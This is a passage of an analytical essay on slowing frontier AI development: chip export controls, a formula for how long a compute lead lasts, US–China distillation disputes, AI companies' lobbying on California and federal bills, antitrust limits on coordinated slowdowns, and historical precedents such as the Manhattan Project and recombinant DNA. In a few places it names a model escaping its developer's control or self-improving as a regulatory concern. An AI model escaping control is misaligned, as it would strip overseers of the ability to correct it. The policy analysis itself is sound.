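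These forecasts date from the first week of the rule. Moonshot's is for a complete loss of access, which licences or smaller rentals might prevent. But if Chinese developers as a group dropped to half speed, American developers could do the same without losing any of their lead. Export controls would then make it much easier for the United States to slow down, which is their role in Amodei's plan.

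These controls don't produce a slowdown by themselves, because others can rent the chips that Chinese developers can't. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres have been sounding out American clients to replace their Chinese ones, and that the price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. If American developers rent the spare chips, the rule will have moved computing power from Chinese developers to American ones.

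### How long an advantage in chips lasts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a rival with fewer chips can eventually match the leader's current models.

Suppose the rival has *k* times less computing power than the leader, and better methods make training *g* times more efficient every year. After *t* years, the rival's chips can do what *g*<sup>*t*</sup> times as many could do with today's methods. The rival reaches the leader's present level when *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *k*, so it trails by

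*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*) years.

If the leader has ten times as much computing power and efficiency triples every year, the rival is 2.1 years behind.

Three is a reasonable value of *g* for a normal year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Anthropic also uses threefold in its example of a normal year. But Anthropic has since concluded that progress has sped up enough to meet its threshold, roughly double the normal pace. If methods now make two years' progress in one, *g* is 9. The best current estimate is therefore probably between 3 and 9, and 9 is more likely inside the leading companies than elsewhere.

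The formula also assumes that the rival never gets more chips. If its computing power grows *c*-fold a year, its total yearly progress is *g* × *c*, which replaces *g* in the formula. The table gives the rival's lag in months.

| Leader's advantage in computing power | Rival improves 3-fold a year | 9-fold | 81-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 times | 25 | 13 | 6 |
| 20 times | 33 | 16 | 8 |
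| 100 times | 50 | 25 | 13 |

The 3-fold column is for a year in which methods improve at their normal pace and the rival gets no new chips. The 9-fold column applies if the rival's chips also triple, or if it gets no new chips but methods improve at twice the normal pace. The 81-fold column applies if chips and methods both improve ninefold.

With a tenfold advantage in computing power, the last two columns give a lag of 6 to 13 months. That is close to Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The match could be partly luck, since nobody outside the companies knows the real ratio.

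Within a given column, each doubling of the leader's advantage adds the same amount of time. An increase from 10 to 20 times adds nearly eight months if the rival improves 3-fold a year, but only about two months if it improves 81-fold. Export controls therefore gain less time when progress is faster. They may still be just as good at keeping the United States more powerful, because the leader has ten times as much computing power throughout, and a six-month gap can mean a much larger difference in capability than it used to.

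In his June essay, Amodei compared a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. To get a three-year lead from chips alone, the leader would need 27 times its rival's computing power in the first column, 729 times in the second and more than half a million times in the third.

The real lag could be longer or shorter than these figures. The formula assumes that a rival learns about new methods immediately. If the rival gets no new chips and learns of each method six months late, it falls six months further behind. Some methods may also work better with many chips than with few, which would help the leader.

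On the other hand, the advantage in training a single model depends on how many chips each company uses for it. The leader may need most of its chips to serve customers. If it trains its best model on a quarter of its chips and the rival uses three-quarters of its own, a tenfold advantage shrinks to 3.3-fold. The lag in the first column then falls from 25 months to 13.

Chinese developers also have more reason than anyone to save computation. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two or three trillion. If so, the smaller model partly substituted for the delayed one.

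### Papers, people and stolen weights

Developers have more control over some kinds of know-how than others. They decide what research to publish, and Anthropic has generally withheld work that makes models more capable. But releasing a product can reveal that a method works, which is the most valuable secret about it. This happened with OpenAI's o1.

Keeping employees' knowledge from competitors is much harder than controlling chips. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't let employers enforce agreements not to join a competitor. A company can sue someone who takes its documents, but a researcher who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without taking any documents. Companies can pay people to stay. They can also tell fewer employees about each method, but that slows research.

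Stolen weights would help a rival most. A thief would have the finished model and would need only enough chips to run it, so the lag would be the time the theft took, and the formula above wouldn't apply. Preventing theft is largely up to the company, though defending against a determined state may be beyond any company today. Export law is little help. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also removed a category that the Biden administration had created to control exports of some model weights. That category probably wouldn't have deterred spies, because it covered transfers by companies willing to obey the law.

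### The dispute about distillation

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's models. Once o1 had worked out an answer, the researchers could reuse it as often as they liked.

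On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on a huge scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies allege that the companies used resellers to hide their identities and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. They call distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy and say it makes developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

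China rejected this the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). But AsiaOne reports that in private talks that July, Chinese officials had been open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments.

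The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because distillation can be a normal technique and still break the terms of use a customer agreed to. How much of China's progress it explains is a separate question. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

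The advisory isn't strong evidence for the stronger claim. It gives long lists of models that the companies copied from, but no estimate of how much worse their own models would have been without the copying. Some of the dates are also odd. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but it can't have used them for the R1 that surprised many people in January 2025.

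The delay to GLM-5.5 is better evidence. One of The Business Times' sources said it was partly due to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This suggests that Z.AI had been relying on American models to some extent and couldn't easily replace them, though the evidence is limited to one model and one unnamed source. Distillation also can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips, so calling it "the core" is probably too strong for a company that still has to train a model with trillions of parameters.

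In the formula, distillation partly makes up for a shortage of chips. If it halves the computation a rival needs to reach the leader's level, a tenfold disadvantage becomes fivefold, and the lag in the first column falls from 25 months to 18. Export controls that then doubled the leader's advantage would only return the lag to 25 months.

### How releases set followers' speed

Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, so a leading developer's release decisions partly determine how fast its followers progress. Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that by late July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of leading American systems, even though the company had comparatively little computing power. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant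 amount of data from Fable 5. If they are right, Moonshot collected the data and trained K3 on it within about seven weeks of Fable 5's release.

Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3 before June, since nobody trains a model of that kind from scratch in seven weeks. According to allegations Yu reports, it may also have used chips it wasn't supposed to have. So Fable 5 probably improved K3 rather than making it possible. But Anthropic had trained a model of the same class by February, and if it had released that model to the public then, Moonshot could have started collecting answers four months earlier.

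Developers can make a model harder to copy without keeping it to themselves. They can sell it only to customers whose identity they have checked, or hide the model's reasoning and show only its answers, which gives a rival less to learn from. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly changing the answers to accounts that seem to be distilling. This would spoil the rival's training data, but a company that mistook an honest customer for a rival would give that customer worse answers without telling them.

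All of these measures cost money or annoy customers, and they do much less good if only one company adopts them. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a Chinese developer that Anthropic blocked completely could switch to OpenAI's or Google's models and lose a few months at most. The agencies therefore want the companies to share information about suspicious accounts. Blocking distillation is also a collective action problem, though an easier one than slowing down, because the companies that take part lose some sales to rivals but can keep improving their models.

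If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, as some American officials say, a slowdown in the United States would leave China with less to copy. Those officials need to explain why China would then keep going at the same speed if they also argue that the United States can't slow down because China won't.

A leading AI company could also use its best models internally for longer before selling them. That would keep competitors from training their own models on the outputs, and might give the company more room to slow down. But the company would also have the world's most capable AI systems helping to build its next model while outsiders knew little about them, so whether the public gained any time would depend on what the company did with its lead.

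## How far AI companies shape the laws they call outside constraints

Developers usually talk about AI law as something that happens to them. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Congress can take years to act, and that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses" in that time. Karnofsky said he didn't expect sufficient regulation soon when he defended Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic, where both men work, also lobbies the legislators whose actions they were predicting.

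Federal disclosures for 2024 show that Meta spent more than $24 million on lobbying, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $700,000. These totals cover every subject from privacy to taxes, so they are a poor measure of lobbying on AI safety. The companies' actions on particular bills are more informative.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

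Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models. But in August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. He argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that frontier AI was a matter for Congress. Wiener replied that he would also prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one. He added that companies couldn't avoid the bill by leaving the state, because it covered anyone doing business there. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Musk said California should probably pass it.

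Anthropic offered in July to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It wanted the state to penalise companies mainly after a catastrophe instead of policing their precautions beforehand, and to drop a proposed new regulator. Wiener accepted several of these changes. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic wasn't certain.

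Amodei gave his account of the bill's history in a December 2026 post on X, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reproduces in full in Chinese. He says Anthropic concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, and that all of them hated it. Anthropic, with about 500 staff, didn't count as large. Amodei drafted alternative versions himself and tried to persuade the other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks he nearly succeeded, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He also says one investor threatened him like a mafia boss to make Anthropic oppose the bill outright.

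Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models even when they weren't used for anything risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

If Amodei is right, the large developers together had something close to a veto. But he was a participant, and his account makes Anthropic's strategy look good. Some prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, so Newsom might have vetoed it even if OpenAI had not opposed it. Still, a company that helped defeat a safety law can't reasonably cite the lack of one as an outside constraint.

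### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Wiener removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final votes.

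In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta set up a campaign group the same month to support California candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation, and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, but OpenAI didn't.

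OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group co-sponsoring SB 53. Among other things, OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill. Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was funding its critics.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to 凤凰网科技, Amodei says Anthropic had drafted something stronger, but the bill's author had to compromise until one large company besides Anthropic was at least neutral. That fits Amodei's explanation of the earlier veto, but Newsom may simply have preferred transparency rules, and two bills aren't enough to tell which mattered more.

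Amodei sees SB 53 as a first step that made stronger state bills possible, and says Anthropic played a key part in passing the strongest of them, in Illinois. His critics think SB 53 is a weak law that Anthropic settled for. The Illinois law is some evidence for Amodei's view, because companies that supported SB 53 only to prevent tougher laws would have had no reason to push for one a few months later.

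### The fight over state laws

Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. In their March 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI and Google both asked for federal preemption of state AI rules and warned against a patchwork of different laws. The House's ten-year ban on state AI regulation went further than a single national standard, because it would have put almost nothing in place of the state laws. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times that June. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

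Supporters tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that couldn't void state AI laws by itself but told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them.

Both sides also spent on elections. Leading the Future, a group that campaigns for light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written his state's AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

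Anthropic's position on preemption wavered in 2026. In June, the company told Congress to leave state laws alone unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. The bill would have overridden some state laws. By late November, Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed.

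Congress has so far neither overridden the states nor regulated frontier AI itself. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The companies' influence has clear limits, since even OpenAI, Google and a sympathetic White House couldn't get the ban through the Senate. They have been better at weakening or stopping bills than at passing the ones they want. This is common in American politics, where a bill has to pass many votes and can fail at any of them. A company that says the law moves too slowly can therefore do far more to slow it by opposing a bill than to speed it up by supporting one.

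### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

In his June essay, Amodei explained why he had favoured transparency first instead of asking for stricter rules. He said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. Now he wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

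The draft that Politico obtained was supposed to put this proposal into legal language. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth danger in the June essay, wasn't grounds for blocking a model. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

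The word "imminent" could matter more than the numbers. Suppose testers think a model creates a 2% chance each year that someone will cause an epidemic that kills a million people. That averages 20,000 deaths a year, but a developer's lawyers could argue that no harm is imminent until someone starts making the virus.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said after the backlash that it would revise the text.

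Amodei later took responsibility. He says some congressional offices had asked for legal wording, that his staff shouldn't have made it look like a complete bill, and that the preemption clause was too broad. He hadn't read it. He also says the draft wasn't meant as even a first version of a full law. That is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico when the draft leaked, that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Haste could plausibly explain one bad clause, but the draft legislators received from Anthropic was weaker than what the public had read in Amodei's essay.

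His November essay set out five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes them:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. The government or licensed testers examine the models, with the power to block training as well as release.
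3. Each company takes in embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Developers can't train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability until their safety and security have improved to match.

The June proposal had included outside testing and the power to block a model's release, but not embedded evaluators or either of the last two principles. The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14. If each generation of models depends on the previous one's research, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. The longer wait would therefore have little effect while new generations take several months anyway, but a large effect if AI cut that to a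 few weeks. A developer might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "significant".

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees with him about this and about letting states go further.

OpenAI has been less specific. In May 2025, two years after proposing licensing, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies release models would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements". "Consistent" might mean that the same rules should bind every developer, or that states shouldn't add their own. OpenAI had wanted the latter in 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December he and Brockman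 called for standards to keep people in control of AI.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The original July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards so that rules wouldn't vary by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Republican sponsor of that version, Jay Obernolte, hasn't formally joined the new one.

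| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Condition for release** | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | The model meets government safety standards |
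| **Limits on pace** | None directly | None directly | The regulator can limit growth in capabilities, or in the resources that go into them |

Anthropic has promised that if every competitor near the frontier is careful, it will match their safeguards and delay its models until it can. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making this a duty for every developer. Its safety standards would apply before a company used a model internally, so a developer couldn't avoid them by not releasing the model. The regulator could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

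The MONITOR Act would make safety a condition of release for every developer, but would let each decide how fast to train. In some ways it would write into law what the Trump administration already does informally. The FRONTIER Act would make far fewer promises about safeguards legally binding, because it sets no standard that the safeguards have to meet.

Even the SAFE AI Act would allow the regulator to set a speed limit but not require it to. A Commerce Secretary who thought the United States was in a race with China might never set one. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to start, though the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. If AI keeps improving at twice its normal pace, 18 months will bring as much progress as three normal years, or a 729-fold gain by Anthropic's measure (9 × 9 × 9).

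The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but any of the bills would probably need Trump's signature.

### What competitors may agree on

Without a law requiring it, companies that want to slow down together must agree to do so themselves, and antitrust law restricts such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Serious violations can be crimes, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

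Competitors generally can't justify an agreement to limit competition by saying it protects safety. In the 1970s, an association of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled against the association in 1978 because competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An agreement to slow a technology can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

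An AI developer can lawfully decide by itself to slow down, even after reading that a rival has done so. Developers can also publish safety research, and can probably develop common tests if each stays free to decide what to release. They can lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint appeals to the government. A private agreement to delay models by six months, or to cap the computing power used for training, would be much riskier legally, because it looks like a limit on output.

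This explains why Amodei wrote in September that the government should mediate discussions between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start working on giving people confidence in its safety. These positions are compatible if Altman meant evaluators and shared tests while Amodei also meant limits on the pace of development.

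An American waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004. It has since created a partial safe harbour for standards that competitors set together, but only for sustainability standards.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable than they would be under competition, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

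The complaint relies only on public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They add that Altman went ahead anyway, and that Lehane then confirmed OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

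The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety worries are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The case is less than three months old, and a judge would normally decide first whether the alleged facts, if true, amount to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs' difficulty is that agreeing with an essay isn't the same as agreeing to develop AI at a particular speed. Altman promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, and neither he nor Musk publicly named a model he would delay. The weeks of private work Lehane mentioned could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed.

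Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company that asks whether a discussion is legal must now worry that a plaintiff will quote the question in court.

### Guidance or an exemption

Regulators could reassure the companies by publishing guidance on what competitors may discuss, without granting an antitrust exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission did this in 2014, when they announced that companies could generally share information about hacking threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar statement could cover dangerous capabilities, safety tests and attempts by models to escape control.

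Guidance would work less well for an agreement on pace, because it tells companies what regulators intend to do but doesn't stop subscribers from suing. Only Congress can give reliable protection against private lawsuits, so the subscribers' case slightly strengthens the argument for an exemption, at least for agreements that go beyond sharing information.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Suspicion is reasonable because companies that could lawfully agree to train fewer models would save billions of dollars and might use the same meetings to discuss prices or customers. The public would have no guarantee that the companies used the time gained for safety.

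But an exemption could still require government supervision. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government has let competitors cooperate in emergencies, including on medical supplies in 2020, while officials supervised and the attorney general checked the effect on competition. Congress could write similar conditions into an exemption for AI and make it expire after a year. Amodei's suggestion that the government needn't take part in the discussions is the weakest part of his request, because supervision would separate a safety agreement from an ordinary cartel.

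### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to govern it. Amodei complained in September that Anthropic is accused of this when it advocates regulation. He says he studied economists' work on capture while redrafting SB 1047, and concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics' arguments about AI make almost no sense.

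There is only poor evidence for the charge that large companies want expensive rules to keep small ones out. SB 1047 exempted cheaper models, and SB 53's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, even though they could have afforded to comply more easily than anyone else.

A legal limit on the pace of AI development could still favour whichever company is ahead. A company three months behind the leader but improving 20% faster would catch up in 15 months, but it would never catch up if the law held both to the same pace. Karpf points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei called for slower development.

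It's more plausible that the companies would use a weak national law to prevent stronger ones. They wouldn't need to control a regulator if they could get Congress to give it very little power. OpenAI and Google asked for preemption in 2025 without proposing strict federal rules to replace the state laws it would override, and Anthropic's leaked draft combined preemption with a high bar for blocking models.

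The companies' best reply is that a binding rule can solve a collective action problem that voluntary restraint can't. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company gets 5 for racing alone, 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. A fine of more than 2 for racing makes holding back the better choice whatever the other company does. Both then get 4 instead of 2, so each should want a law that could fine it. A fine between 1 and 2 helps less, because each company then holds back only if it expects the other to. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly change the decisions of a company that spends billions on a data centre.

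A developer that asks for regulation may be trying to escape a race it dislikes, to protect its position, or both. Even if only a binding rule can solve the problem, it doesn't follow that the companies should write that rule.

Amodei argues that developers know things legislators don't. For example, he says that a law letting the government block any model as it pleases may be more lenient in practice than one that makes it justify its decision in court, even though the first sounds stricter, because often nobody forces an agency with arbitrary power to be rigorous. This is a fair point, particularly when the president is friendly with some of the companies. But a court case takes time, and a developer could keep selling the model in the meantime. Legislators could address both worries by letting the regulator halt a model at once and making it defend the order in court within a few weeks.

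A better test of a company's motives is how it treats a strong bill that somebody else wrote. According to 凤凰网科技, Amodei has promised that Anthropic will support or try to amend state and federal bills based on how well they fit his five principles. The SAFE AI Act fits them fairly well because it includes evaluators inside the companies, the power to block models before internal use, and limits on pace. The charge of capture will be much harder to believe if Anthropic and OpenAI campaign for the bill, or for amendments that would shorten its 18-month delay. If they praise its aims but lobby for higher thresholds, they will be helping to produce the slow, weak legislation they say they have to plan around.

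## When earlier technologies were held back by agreement

A joint slowdown in AI would require rival companies, and eventually rival governments, to give up something that each expects the others to build. People have sometimes done this with other technologies. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of people delaying a technology, abandoning it or never building it, though he says many need more research. *Paths Untaken* (2022) mentions weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. Maas thinks people underestimate how often this happens because weapons that were never built are much less well known than those that were.

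Many of Maas's examples don't help much in judging whether an agreement could work. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them, and bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons. The five cases below are closer to AI because in each, some people thought the technology was dangerous, and a person, company or country that held back alone might have left the technology to others.

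An agreement can stop a technology, delay it, or forbid some of its uses. A delay can be worthwhile even if the technology eventually arrives. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that can't undo a technology but learns about its dangers over time, partly by developing it and partly by waiting. Going slower today lets that society halt later if it learns the next step is too dangerous.

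### The atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In early 1939, after chemists in Germany had split uranium, he asked other physicists to stop publishing their work on fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and Szilard's colleagues in New York then published too. That August, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

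The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable, but Germany never made a serious attempt to build one. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* dates Hitler's decision against a full bomb programme to June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago. German officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Allies found this out slowly. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that the head of the Alsos Mission, an American team investigating German research, had concluded by November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to have one soon.

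Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the American bomb project to deter Hitler. When he learned there was no German bomb to deter, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons others had for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some were afraid for their careers. Most, he says, were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

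The Manhattan Project continued after many of its scientists' reason for joining had gone. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, had already said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. A developer who says it is building AI only because of a rival might likewise find other reasons to continue if the rival stopped.

In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. His departure couldn't have much influence, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos made him promise not to discuss his reasons. The official reason was his worry about his wife in Poland. Dickens's hope that a company could alarm governments by shutting down depends on the company's reasons being public.

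Belfield thinks the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. The United States would have found the cost hard to justify in peacetime, and the Soviet Union caught up in four years partly by spying on the American project. This estimate is a guess about a very different history, and it doesn't show that Szilard was wrong in 1939. He couldn't know what Germany would do, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a disaster. The case for continuing was much weaker by the end of 1944.

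During the war, the two sides had no way to agree on restraint or inspect each other, but afterwards they had a chance to do both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies of this period, when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. One lesson the review draws from other researchers is that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Goldstein and Salib expect the same problem in a deal with China on AI.

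### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students, mentioned the plan at a summer course. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was horrified and insisted that they stop. Mertz gave up the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first but also agreed to hold off.

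In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria. Researchers began asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, and some of them were planning the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up about two years earlier. "I was really shocked," Berg says in Time's *Doomsday*. This is a very clear historical example of replaceability, in which one laboratory gives up an experiment out of caution and others prepare to do it.

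In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter advised caution, but not deferral, for experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

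Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. Waiting did them fairly little harm, since they could do other research in the meantime and nobody lost a discovery to a rival who ignored the moratorium. The letter also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so researchers had reason to expect a decision soon.

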